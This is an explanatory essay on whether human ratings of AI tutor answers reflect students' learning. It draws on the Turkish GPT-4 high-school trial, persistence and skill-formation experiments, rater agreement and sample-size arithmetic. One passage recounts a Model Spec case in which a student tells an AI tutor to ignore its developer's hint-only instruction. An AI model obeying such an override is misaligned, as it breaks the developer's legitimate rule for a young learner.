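# Can Human Ratings Detect When AI Answers Reduce Learning?

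## What raters judge and why learning can escape them

People rate very large numbers of AI assistants' answers. Users press thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, paid workers pick the better of two replies, and teachers score tutoring conversations against lists of criteria. Developers use these judgments to compare models and to train new ones. Students, however, usually need an answer to also help them do the next problem alone. Researchers in education and AI have begun to ask whether ratings reflect how an answer strengthens or weakens that ability.

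OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, includes an example that shows the difficulty. A developer has told an AI tutor to give a 9th-grade student hints but not the solution. The student tells it to ignore that instruction and solve an algebra word problem step by step. OpenAI approves a reply that offers to work through the problem together and asks how the student would turn the description into an equation. It classes a reply that goes straight to the full solution as a violation. The verdict depends on who gave which instruction, because developers outrank users in OpenAI's scheme, and it would be the same even if the full solution taught the student more.

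Suppose a rater sees both replies without the developer's instruction. The full solution uses w for the width, sets w(w + 3) = 40, rearranges this to w² + 3w − 40 = 0, factors it into (w − 5)(w + 8) = 0, discards the negative root and arrives at 5 metres by 8. The rater can check every line. The hint contains one question and no answer. The rater can judge its tone and whether the equation is the right place to start, but can only guess whether a 14-year-old would know what to do next.

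Neither text shows whether the student could solve a similar problem unaided a week later, such as finding the dimensions of a rectangle that is 4 metres longer than it is wide and has an area of 60 square metres. The full solution may have supplied the one step the student was missing, or the student may have copied it without reading it. The hint may have led the student to write the equation, or to leave and ask another chatbot.

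### How people rate answers

The simplest rating is a thumbs up or down on a single reply. Numerical scales allow finer distinctions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a typical five-point scale, from "very poor" for an incorrect or unhelpful reply to "excellent" for one that is correct, clear and notably helpful. In a pairwise preference, the type of rating developers mostly train on, the rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Some versions also let the rater indicate how much better it is or choose a tie. The textbook cautions that the chosen response only has to be better than the other, and both may be wrong. Presumably, a rater could also prefer one response when neither teaches the user anything.

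A learner rating comes from the person who used the AI. An outside rater is anyone else who judges the response or the conversation, such as a crowd worker, a professional labeller, a teacher or an expert in teaching. Some outside raters use a rubric, a fixed list of criteria with a scale for each, and others say which reply they like.

Students and educators tend to want different kinds of help from AI tutors. *Design Implications for Student and Educator Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools* (2026), a survey about AI tools for programming courses, found that 68% of students preferred direct help, while 62% of educators preferred indirect support such as hints. A developer's idea of a good tutor would therefore depend on which group they asked.

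The wording of the scale matters too. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) describes a course in which students could rate an AI tutor's feedback after each failed submission. The top score meant "helpful, all fixed" and the next meant "helpful, not all fixed". A student who followed this scale literally would give the top score to any feedback that fixed their submission. The researchers collected several thousand ratings, covering about 38% of the submissions they sampled, and state that they do not claim perceived helpfulness reflects learning.

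According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company compares models by giving a candidate to a small number of users and looking at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Developers also use ratings in training, often through a reward model, which learns from people's preferences to predict what they will like and then scores the assistant's answers.

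Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 responses that 1,396 people had scored from 1 to 100. The participants had first said how much they cared about seven qualities, including factuality, fluency, safety and helpfulness; none of the qualities concerned learning. The researchers then computed features from the text of each response, including proxies for the surveyed qualities. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey had not mentioned, were at least as strongly associated with the scores as those proxies. The data date from late 2023, when models were weaker than today's, and a textual proxy for helpfulness is crude. Still, a hint is short, has little formatting and can look like a refusal, so it may start at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to teaching.

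Timing also limits what raters can judge. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* that developers often collect feedback before the user has acted on an answer, checked it or experienced its consequences. For a student, the consequence may be an exam result weeks later.

### Doing well with help and doing it alone

Psychologists separated performance from learning long before chatbots existed. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (Yan, Greiff and colleagues, 2025) describes performance as what a person observably does during a task, often with outside support, and learning as a lasting change that lets the person retain a skill and use it independently elsewhere. It gives the example of a student who crams all night, does well on the test and cannot use the material later.

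Assisted performance and learning can diverge within a single homework session, because the AI assistant does part of the task. Assisted performance is how well a person does while the AI is available. Learning is a lasting change in what the person can do or explain without it. *Agentivism* (2026), which proposes a theory of learning for the age of AI, offers a practical criterion: the learner can later explain, adapt or apply what they achieved with AI, with less support or none. Researchers usually measure learning with an unaided test, which students take without AI after a period of study or practice.

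Learning and immediate success at a task are easy to confuse, even for specialists. A meta-analysis of 69 studies set out to measure how ChatGPT and similar tools affect student learning, and reported an effect on academic performance. Yan and colleagues criticise the meta-analysis and suspect that much of this effect was immediate success at the task.

A learning loss is a lower score on an unaided test than the same people would have had without the AI, or with a different response from it. Researchers compare groups because they can't observe the same student under both conditions. In a trial that *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises, high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better in maths practice and then 17% worse on an unaided exam than students who had practised without it. Anyone who rated the assistant during practice would have rated it while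 it was raising scores.

A different confusion arises when raters agree with one another. Agreement is how far raters give the same judgments, right or wrong. Researchers often report it as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two teachers judge 100 pairs of replies like the two about the garden. Each picks the full solution in 80 pairs, and they reach the same verdict in 90. By chance alone, they would agree at a rate of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.69. That is respectable agreement, but the calculation uses no student test scores.

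Predictive validity is how well a rating predicts the outcome it stands for, which here is the unaided test score. To find it, someone would have to give the two replies in each pair to comparable groups of students, test both groups without AI, and count how often the teachers' favourite produced the higher average. Among the 90 pairs on which the teachers agreed, the count might come out at 80, or 45, or 20, and kappa would be 0.69 every time. (Agreement is still worth something. If raters' verdicts on the same reply are close to random, no single rater's verdict will predict much.)

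Thomas and Borchers (2025), in *Beyond Agreement*, argue that educational AI researchers rely too heavily on agreement when deciding which labels to trust, and should ask whether labels help to improve learning. Their position paper mainly offers an argument rather than a test. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) provides some evidence from AI models that diagnosed students' difficulties in maths tutoring dialogues. Models from three families agreed more with each other than with the human consensus, and they erred in the same direction. However, the study judged the models against human opinion, which is itself a rating that would need to be checked against what students learned.

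Few researchers have made that check. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) coded 88 studies of tutors built on language models. Of these, 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching in some form, 10 measured learning in real people, and one tested transfer to new material or retention after a delay. Many of the studies never set out to show that anyone learned, so the low counts don't mean that they failed. The counts do mean that most of what the field knows about good AI tutoring consists of judgments about replies and conversations.

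### Wrong answers, replaced effort and false confidence

An assistant most obviously fails a student when its answer is wrong. If it adds the sides of the garden where it should multiply them, it will write w + (w + 3) = 40 and report a width of 18.5 metres and a length of 21.5. A rater who multiplies those numbers gets nearly 398 square metres instead of 40 and knows the answer is wrong. Raters miss errors when they are hurried or cannot do the algebra, but anyone able to check the text can find the error there.

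A correct answer can fail the student by replacing the student's effort. In the garden problem, the hard part is turning a sentence into an equation, and the full solution does this in its first line. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark of harms in AI tutoring, includes several versions of this failure. Two of them are "shortcut temptation", where a reply makes getting the answer quickly more attractive than working through the problem, and loss of ownership, where the tutor does the thinking and leaves the learner with little to decide. An outside rater can use these criteria to see that a reply lets the student skip the work, but can't tell from the reply whether the student did. One student might struggle for twenty minutes before comparing her attempt with the solution, while a classmate given the same solution pastes it into his homework.

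A tutor can get the mathematics right and still not give students the help they need. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tested 20 assistants as maths tutors with simulated students, each with a profile of needs, such as a wish to try first and get a hint. In 37% to 68% of conversations with correct mathematics, depending on the problem set, the tutor left at least one need partly or wholly unmet. Tutors gave demonstrations more readily than they let students attempt a problem when the students had asked to. Because the students were simulated, these figures describe how tutors behave and don't measure how much anyone would have learned.

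A correct answer can also leave the student with false confidence. The student reads the garden solution, follows each line and concludes that they could have done it themselves. *The generative paradox* (2026) cites two studies of logical reasoning by Fernandes and colleagues, with 698 participants, in which AI help made people more accurate but they substantially overestimated how well they had done. The participants were judging their performance with the AI, not what they could do later without it, but the error plausibly carries over.

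False confidence often accompanies replaced effort, though one can occur without the other. A student who knowingly copies a solution has skipped the work but can still study before the exam, while a student who wrongly believes they already have the skill has no reason to. An outside rater who sees only the reply can't detect that belief, and the student will report it as knowledge.

The wrong answer is the only one of these failures that a rater can detect from the text alone. To detect the others, the rater would need to know what the student did with the reply and what the student could do afterwards.

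### When less learning is a harm

Whether a learning loss harms someone depends on what they wanted from the answer. Someone buying edging for a flower bed needs the numbers 5 and 8. Being given them may leave that person no better at quadratic equations the next day than a hint would have, or perhaps a little worse. This could count as a learning loss under the definition above, but the gardener still got what they wanted. For a student with an exam on Friday, the same reply with the same effect is a harm. *The generative paradox* makes a similar point about ability, noting that the same contribution from an AI can be peripheral for an expert, an essential accommodation for one learner and a substitute for another's thinking.

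Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, accepts reliance that "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. That changes if the person has said they want to improve, or if the model can reasonably infer that dependence is against their interest. The document also distinguishes a user's immediate desires from the final goals behind them. The gardener and the student could use identical words to ask for a step-by-step solution to the garden problem, so a rater who sees only the prompt and two replies has to guess which goal to judge the replies by.

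A serious objection to acting on such guesses is that an adult who asks for the answer has made a decision, and an assistant that gives a hint instead overrules it based on a theory about what is good for them. Anthropic describes paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives human autonomy and intellectual freedom as reasons for having models follow a chain of command, even when some people would disagree with the result. The objection is strong for a general-purpose chatbot, where nobody asked for lessons, and weaker in the original garden case, where the user is a child in a class and the tutor's developer chose the rule.

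The objection also has a practical side. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) describes a tutor that withholds solutions by default and gives progressively stronger hints, with a final level that only the instructor can unlock. Even its designers warn that if a tutor refuses too often, students give up on it and go back to chatbots without such limits.

The usual reply is that a user may want both the answer and the skill, so a direct answer satisfies one desire at the expense of the other. Some students describe themselves this way. In *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), a study of attitudes to AI tutors, students said that when stuck they preferred hints that let them keep reasoning, and rarely wanted a direct answer. This contrasts with the 68% of programming students who preferred direct help. The difference may partly be that the two groups had different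 situations in mind, since the programming study links its students' preference to deadlines and the strain of debugging. Both results also describe general preferences, and Chen and colleagues found that people's stated priorities were a poor guide to the concrete features they later rewarded.

If users do hold both wishes, an assistant can often respect them without overruling anyone, by asking what the answer is for or by offering a hint first and the full solution on request. The rating is still hard to interpret. A student who gives the full garden solution a thumbs-up the night before the homework is due may be accurately reporting that it met the first wish, but no one has yet tested whether it met the second.

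## How a loss of learning is measured

Researchers need an experiment to find out whether the full garden solution also taught students the skill. They might recruit 800 students who are learning quadratic equations and randomly assign each to practise with either a textbook or a chatbot that writes out full solutions. After an hour, they take the chatbot away, give everyone the same test and compare the two groups' average scores. Most trials of AI and learning follow this plan, but they vary in ways that change what the result means.

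The random draw is needed because students who choose to get help differ from those who do without. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of people solving logic puzzles, participants who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, against 3.86 for those who had not asked. The help may have held them back, or slower solvers may have been more likely to ask for it. The researchers tried to separate the two explanations with a statistical model that included each person's initial ability. A random draw separates them without such a model, because it spreads slow and fast solvers across the groups. The AI also has to be removed before the test, because participants' scores while they used it overestimated how well they did afterwards.

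Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes K₀ for what a person can do unaided at the start and K₁ for what they can do unaided after a period of use. In that notation, the experiment estimates

effect of the AI = average (K₁ − K₀) with AI − average (K₁ − K₀) without AI

Suppose both groups start at 30 points out of 100, and the textbook group finishes at 56 and the chatbot group at 50. Both groups have learned, but the chatbot's effect relative to the textbook is −6 points, which is a learning loss. Random assignment makes the starting scores roughly equal, so some researchers skip the first test and compare only the final scores.

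The result also depends on what the control group does. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, point out that some trials compare AI with another active form of teaching, such as human tutoring, so a poor result may only mean that the alternative was good. They also note that students in many trials decide how long to work, so a chatbot user who finishes early may learn less simply by studying less. They gave everyone the same 35 minutes. This isolates how much students learn per minute but leaves out the temptation to stop early, which is a large part of using a chatbot at home.

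### What different tests capture

A test straight after practice is the easiest to run, and students have no time to drop out before it. It shows what they can do while the material is fresh, which may include repeating steps they will forget within days. Contractor and Reyes tested 211 undergraduates on unfamiliar topics such as gene editing, first right after the study period and again about a week later. Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other students on the first test and 3.9 points higher on the second, and both groups had forgotten some of the material. The later test was unannounced, so few students looked anything up in between. Longer gaps are rare. Fan cites one trial with a surprise test after 45 days, on which chatbot users scored 11 points below students who had studied without one.

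Delaying the test can also reverse the ranking of two kinds of practice. Fan describes "desirable difficulties", a long-standing finding in psychology that practice often produces more durable learning when it feels harder. A test given only on the day of practice may therefore miss part of the benefit of a hint.

Transfer problems differ from the ones students practised. If students practised using a quadratic equation to find the dimensions of a rectangular garden, another garden problem with new measurements shows whether they can repeat the method. A transfer problem might ask when a thrown ball lands, to test whether they recognise a quadratic equation when the problem doesn't involve a rectangle.

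Written explanations show whether a student knows why a step works. Contractor and Reyes had students write an unaided 20-minute essay in the second session. Three or four graders, who did not know which students had used AI, scored each essay. These human raters judged the students' own work instead of the AI's. In some fields, a single score leaves out too much detail. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, separately tested whether software developers could understand the concepts behind a new programming library, read code that used it and find bugs.

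Persistence matters because a student who gives up on hard problems gets less practice. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) measured persistence by how often people used a skip button. They gave paid online participants a series of fraction problems and told them there was no penalty for wrong answers. Some participants had an AI assistant, which the researchers removed without warning before the last three problems. In the first experiment, this group skipped 20% of those three problems, compared with 11% for the control group. In a larger replication, the rates were 10% and 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

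A skipped problem counts as unsolved, so a lower unaided score can reflect a loss of patience as well as skill. The difference matters most when nothing depends on the test. Liu and colleagues paid participants the same regardless of their scores, whereas a student in an exam has a reason to keep trying.

### The Turkish high-school trial

The 48% gain in practice and the 17% loss in the unaided exam come from a trial that Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) report in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2025. They ran the trial in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Turkey, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty mathematics classes. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design in detail.

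Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. A teacher first reviewed a topic on the board. Students then worked through practice problems, and finally took an exam with no books or laptops. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions, and since the school had itself placed students in ordinary classes at random, this amounted to a random draw of students. (They left the honours classes out of the main analysis for that reason.)

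The control group practised with textbooks and course notes. A second group could also use a plain chat interface to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which the researchers had instructed to help with the problem and follow the student's instructions carefully. The third group had a tutor with safeguards, built on the same model. The researchers gave it the correct solution and the mistakes teachers expected students to make, and instructed it to give hints but never the full answer.

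Teachers had written a similar practice problem for each exam problem. In one practice problem, 11th-graders had to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. In the matching exam problem, they had to find the line through (1, −2) perpendicular to −x + 2y = 4. A student who had worked out the practice problem would know to find the slope of the given line, adapt it and substitute the point, but one who had only copied down 2x − 3y + 13 = 0 would have the correct answer without a method to use in the exam.

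| | Control | Plain chat | Guarded tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score, out of 100 | 28 | 42 | 65 |
| Unaided exam score, out of 100 | 32 | 27 | 32 |
| Exam difference from control, in SD | – | −0.19 | −0.01 |

Students with the guarded tutor scored 127% higher in practice than the control group. On the exam, the plain-chat group scored 17% lower than the control group, a difference of 5.4 points. The percentage sounds larger than the point difference because the exam was hard and the control group averaged only 32 points.

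Expressing the loss in standard deviations (SD) avoids some of this confusion. The SD measures how widely scores spread around their average, and in the control group it was 27.7 points. Dividing the 5.4-point loss by 27.7 gives 0.19 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, this loss would move a student from the middle of the control group to about the 42nd percentile. That is a substantial effect in education. Contractor and Reyes cite a review of 747 randomised trials of educational programmes in which the median effect was 0.10 SD.

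The size of an effect in standard deviations (SDs) depends on how spread out the scores are, which varies with who takes the test and how long it is. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, the AI group's advantage after a week was 54% of its original size in percentage points but 75% in SDs, because scores on the longer second test were less spread out.

The 17% figure comes from an analysis that adjusts for students' previous grades, their teacher and several other factors. The simpler comparison that Bastani and colleagues registered in advance found a loss of 3.5 points, or about 0.13 SD. Both losses are unlikely to be due to chance. The guarded tutor's effect is less certain, despite the matching scores of 32, because the margin of error runs from a loss of about 0.1 SD to a slightly smaller gain.

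A rater choosing between two replies compares one kind of AI help with another, so the closest match in this trial is how the guarded tutor did against the plain chat. In the simple comparison, the guarded group scored 2.8 points higher on the exam than the plain chat group.

### What the students believed

The researchers gave students a short survey at the end of each exam, before it was marked. One question was "How much do you think you learned from this whole class session?" Students also reported how well they thought they had done in the exam, how useful the practice had been, and how many minutes of exam time they would give up to have the AI's help. The researchers therefore had learner ratings and unaided scores from the same people in the same hour, which is rare in trials.

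Students in the plain-chat group did worse on the exam than the control group but did not report learning significantly less or doing significantly worse. Students in the guarded group did no better than the control group, yet they rated their exam performance higher and their practice as more useful. Compared with the control group, students with the plain chat would have given up just over two more minutes of exam time for AI help, and those with the guarded tutor nearly four more. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the students were overly optimistic.

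The evidence supports this for the guarded tutor. It is weaker for the plain chat, because the survey may not have been sensitive enough to detect a loss of this size. Students with better past grades did rate their exam performance higher, so the ratings carried some information. By the paper's estimates, a gap in past grades that predicted a 5.4-point difference in exam scores corresponded to a difference of about 0.10 in the ratings, on the researchers' statistical scale. The plain-chat group's ratings were 0.02 below control on that scale, give or take 0.15. The survey therefore cannot show whether these students missed the loss entirely or were as aware of it as weaker students are of being weaker.

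The ratings did put the two chatbots in the right order. The guarded tutor's average was higher than the plain chat's on learning, exam performance and usefulness, although the paper compares each only with the control group and some of the gaps are small. A developer using these ratings to choose between the two would have picked the one that did less damage, but would have had no clear warning that the plain chat was worse than a textbook.

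### How much of the loss came from wrong answers

The two chatbots differed in accuracy as well as in how readily they gave answers. Bastani and colleagues asked the plain chat "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It was right 51% of the time, used a wrong method 42% of the time and made an arithmetic error 8% of the time. The guarded tutor had the teachers' solutions and rarely made mistakes. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, raised the possibility that the plain chat's errors contributed to the loss of learning. If these errors explained all of it, the trial would show that incorrect answers reduce learning, and a rater who checked the algebra could have predicted the problem.

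To test whether GPT-4's wrong methods had misled students, the researchers used the pairing of practice and exam problems. If students had been misled, the damage should be worst on exam problems whose practice versions GPT-4 tended to get wrong. During practice, the plain-chat group's advantage was about 45 points smaller on a problem that GPT-4 always solved by a wrong method than on one where it never did. On the exam, the corresponding difference was about 3 points, with a margin of error of 8. The researchers also expected students who were reading the solutions to catch arithmetic slips more easily than wrong methods, but both kinds of error lowered practice scores by similar amounts. They infer that students were mostly copying. This is consistent with the chat logs, where the most common opening messages in the plain chat were requests for the answer and pasted copies of the question.

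Their estimates also allow a rough split of the loss. For a practice problem that GPT-4 always got right, the predicted exam loss is 3.5 points. Errors at their average rates add about 2 more. By this estimate, a little over a third of the loss came from wrong answers and the rest from something else, presumably copying. These figures are imprecise, and the 3.5 points alone could be due to chance. The error rates may also reflect something else about the problems, because students with the guarded tutor, who saw few errors, also did somewhat worse than expected on the exam problems paired with practice problems GPT-4 got wrong.

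Liu and colleagues provide better evidence that correct answers can do harm. They put the solution to each fraction problem in GPT-5's instructions, so anyone who typed "answer?" got the right one. In the replication, people who had been given this assistant solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the control group. This shows that scores can fall even when the AI makes no mistakes. It doesn't show how much of the Turkish loss came from mistakes, because the participants were adults doing a 15-minute online task and some of the gap may be due to lost patience.

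Current models seldom get high-school mathematics wrong, so their errors would probably do little damage in a repeat of the Turkish trial. The total loss of learning might not shrink by much, though, because students have more reason to copy reliable answers.

### What it costs to detect a loss

Even with a random draw, one group will usually contain slightly stronger students than the other. With n people in each group, chance typically moves the difference between the two averages by about √(2/n) SD, a quantity called the standard error. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of finding one that exists. To meet both standards, the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times the standard error. For a difference of 0.2 SD, about the size of the Turkish loss, this gives

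n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392

people in each group, or 784 in total. Halving the effect to 0.1 SD quadruples the requirement, to 1,568 per group.

Adjusting for past grades and other information about students reduces the number of students needed. In the Turkish trial, these adjustments accounted for about 39% of the variation in exam scores. If they accounted for as much in another trial, about 240 students per group would be enough. Assigning whole classes raises the number, because classmates share a teacher and tend to resemble one another. With classes of 20 and a tenth of the variation lying between classes, researchers would need 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many students as the basic formula gives. Fan recommends planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 SD in real courses and arrives at samples in the thousands.

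Most studies are far smaller. Fan cites a review of 56 studies in which only 21% met minimum requirements for statistical power. With 50 people per group, a study has about a 17% chance of detecting a true loss of 0.2 SD, so failing to find a loss is weak evidence that there is none. With groups of this size, an observed difference must be at least 0.39 SD to be statistically significant, so any significant loss the study reports will be about twice the true loss or more.

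Measuring a loss of learning is also expensive. Liu and colleagues paid $3.40 for a 15-minute online session, so 784 people would cost about $2,700. Contractor and Reyes paid students $50 for attending two supervised sessions, so the same number would cost about $39,000 before prizes, staff and grading. Either amount pays for one comparison between two kinds of help. Checking each of the 90 pairs of replies on which the two imaginary teachers agreed would take more than 70,000 students, while a teacher can judge a pair in a minute or two.

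Researchers could use fewer participants by pooling all 90 pairs. They would randomly give students either the reply that the teachers preferred or the one they rejected, and test whether the preferred replies taught more on average. If the average difference were 0.2 SD, this would again need about 784 people. The result would show whether the teachers' preferences predict learning overall, but not which of their 90 choices were wrong.

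### Dropouts, cheating and unused chatbots

When people leave a trial, its randomly assigned groups can become less comparable, especially if one group loses more of its weak students than another. In the Turkish trial, students missed 12.3% of sessions on average, at similar rates in all three groups. Contractor and Reyes kept 97% of their students for the second session, perhaps because those who skipped it would have received $5 instead of $50.

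Researchers can also create the imbalance through their rules for excluding participants. In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, to remove people who couldn't do basic fractions. But people with the assistant could reach three by asking it for answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed a quarter of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, which probably left more weak students in the AI group. The researchers pointed out the flaw and ran the replication with an unaided test at the start. Exclusions were then about equal, and the estimated loss fell from 0.42 SD to 0.19 SD.

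Cheating is harder to rule out because students can easily open a chatbot in another tab. Contractor and Reyes had two supervisors in each room, but students still broke the rules on the first test, more often in the group that had just been using AI. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for roughly a fifth of that group's advantage on the first test. Nobody broke the rules a week later, so the delayed result is more trustworthy, although it is smaller and less certain, with a 7% probability of arising by chance alone.

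When tests are unsupervised, cheating can make a loss of learning look like a gain. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* tracked millions of interactions on a mathematics platform in the years after ChatGPT appeared. Fan reports that scores on later tests of the same knowledge fell when students were supervised and rose when they weren't. According to FutureEd, an education think tank, the changes appeared only in problems that are easy to hand to an AI. The researchers couldn't see students' other screens and had no randomly chosen control group, so they could only infer AI use, but it is hard to think of another explanation for that pattern.

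In Contractor and Reyes's trial, about 70% of the students allowed to use AI did so. The difference of 0.28 SD on the first test is therefore the effect of being allowed to use it, averaged over users and non-users. If permission made no difference to students who didn't use AI, the effect on those who did must have been larger, and the researchers estimate it at 0.41 SD. A school deciding whether to permit chatbots needs the lower figure, but the higher one is more relevant to judging ratings, because only users can rate the AI's answers. Simply comparing users with non-users would lose the benefit of random assignment, because students who choose to use AI may differ in other ways from those who don't.

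Finally, a test may not cover what the AI taught. The Turkish exam closely matched the practice problems, which made it sensitive to whether students had done the work, but a student who used the chat to clear up an older confusion about fractions would have got little credit for it. The exam's difficulty may also have hidden some harm, because students who would have scored near zero anyway could not have scored much lower. Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, lists further limits, including the single school and the short-term outcomes. Dolan also quotes Alp Sungu, one of the trial's lead researchers, who calls for much more work on long-term learning.

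*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a British classroom trial, also measured immediate success, which its researchers describe as a partial glimpse of learning. They suggest giving each student one kind of support for several months and using external, standardised tests. These tests cover so much material that a few chatbot sessions would barely change scores, so a trial using them would need much longer exposure or far more than 392 students in each group.

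## When AI answers reduce learning and when they increase it

A rating that tracked learning would be low for the plain chat in the Turkish trial and high for help that leaves students better at working alone. Researchers have found both kinds of help, and which kind a student gets depends mostly on whether the AI replaces the student's effort or supports it. Even the full solution to the garden problem can support effort if the student has already written the equation and is stuck on the factoring.

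In these studies, some people learned well from complete answers, and students learned no more from some AI tutors designed to guide them than from an ordinary chatbot, so giving hints instead of full answers doesn't always increase learning.

### Ten minutes with a reliable assistant

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 people for three experiments on persistence, two of which used fraction problems. In the third, 201 people answered reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American university admission test. They answered one question alone, then five with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar, and then three more without it. The control group's sidebar contained general test-taking tips and disappeared at the same point, so both groups lost a sidebar.

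| Unaided problems | People analysed | Solved (AI group / control) | Skipped (AI group / control) | Gap in problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 307 | 57% / 73% | 20% / 11% | 0.42 SD |
| Fractions, replication | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | 0.19 SD |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 0.42 SD |

The replication is more reliable than the first experiment because its exclusions were fairer. The reading result is unlikely to be due to chance, but with 168 people, the true gap could be from about 0.1 to 0.7 SD.

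The reading gap probably reflects effort more than skill, since 13 minutes is too short for the AI group to lose reading skill or for the control group to learn much from five practice passages. The researchers counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the passage in that time. If the AI group had skipped as rarely as the control group, and had solved those extra problems at the control group's rate, it would have closed about 6 points of the 13-point gap. Hurried reading might account for some of the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels like more of a burden. A test taken minutes later can't show whether that effect wears off by the next morning or builds up over months of use.

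In the fraction experiments, participants in every group saw the correct solution after submitting a wrong answer. The control group therefore saw solutions only after attempting a problem, while people with the assistant could get the solution first.

At the end of the fractions replication, the researchers asked people in the AI group how they had used the assistant. Most (61%) said they mainly got answers from it, 27% said they asked for hints or clarifications, and 12% said they hadn't used it. On the final problems, the people who mainly got answers solved 65% and skipped 13%. Those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76% and skipped 5%. The control group's results were similar, at 77% and 7%.

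People who asked the assistant for answers scored 12 points lower than the control group, but this gap may overstate the harm, since less motivated people may have been more likely to ask for answers. People who had the assistant and ignored it solved 89%, which is 12 points more than the control group, although both practised without AI. Ignoring the assistant can't have improved their skills, so they were probably more able or more motivated from the start, and a pretest of three easy fractions failed to detect it. Only the full groups, which differed by 6 points, were randomly assigned. People who asked for hints did about as well as people who had no AI, so even at face value this comparison shows no benefit from hints.

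### Identical help, different results

The logic-puzzle study, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, comes closer to holding the response constant. Its 124 participants used five clues to put six objects in order. Clicking for help revealed the correct position of one object, chosen at random. The simulated assistant was always correct and never explained anything, so participants could not get a better or worse kind of answer by asking differently.

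The researchers gave participants one point for each solved puzzle and deducted either 0.1 or 0.18 points for each request for AI help. People with the smaller deduction asked for help about twice as often as those with the larger one. Between the first and last unaided rounds, they improved by 1.32 correct objects per minute, compared with 1.66 for those with the larger deduction and 1.95 for those who had no AI. This order would be expected if easy help slows learning, but chance could have produced differences this small.

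The researchers also measured what share of their time on each puzzle people spent working alone before first asking for help. In a statistical model that accounted for initial ability, people who worked alone for longer improved more, but the number of times they asked for help made no detectable difference. If one person saw an object revealed after five seconds and another saw the same object revealed after two minutes of trying arrangements, the second would probably improve more. This is a correlation, and people who enjoy puzzles may both think for longer and improve faster. But the quality of the help is unlikely to explain the difference, because the help was always the same.

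Shen and Tamkin saw something similar in a more realistic task. They recruited 52 people with at least a year of Python programming experience to learn Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. Participants had 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete, correct code for both tasks. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as they could, then quizzed them without AI.

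The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.74 SD, even though everyone in it finished both tasks and four of the 26 people in the control group ran out of time on the second. The assistant group was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding bugs. People without the assistant ran into more errors while coding and had to fix them on their own, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. With only 26 people per group, the study may well overestimate the difference.

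Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the people with the assistant into six patterns of use.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it check and fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
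| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

People who had the assistant write all the code averaged 39%, while those who also asked it questions afterwards averaged 86%. The comparison involves only six people, who chose their own approach, so it is more of an anecdote than a finding. Both groups began in almost the same way, by asking for a program and receiving one, and a rater who saw only the generated programs would have had no reason to score them differently. People who kept sending their code back for checking, which can look diligent from the outside, had the lowest scores.

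Contractor and Reyes offer a simple economic model of how one tool can either increase or reduce learning. In the model, a student divides effort between research and writing an essay. Both activities produce knowledge, and writing also improves the essay. An AI tutor increases the knowledge gained from each unit of research, which gives the student a reason to do more of it. If the AI writes the essay instead, the essay's quality no longer depends on the student's work, so the student does less research and less writing. Whether learning rises or falls depends on which effect is larger.

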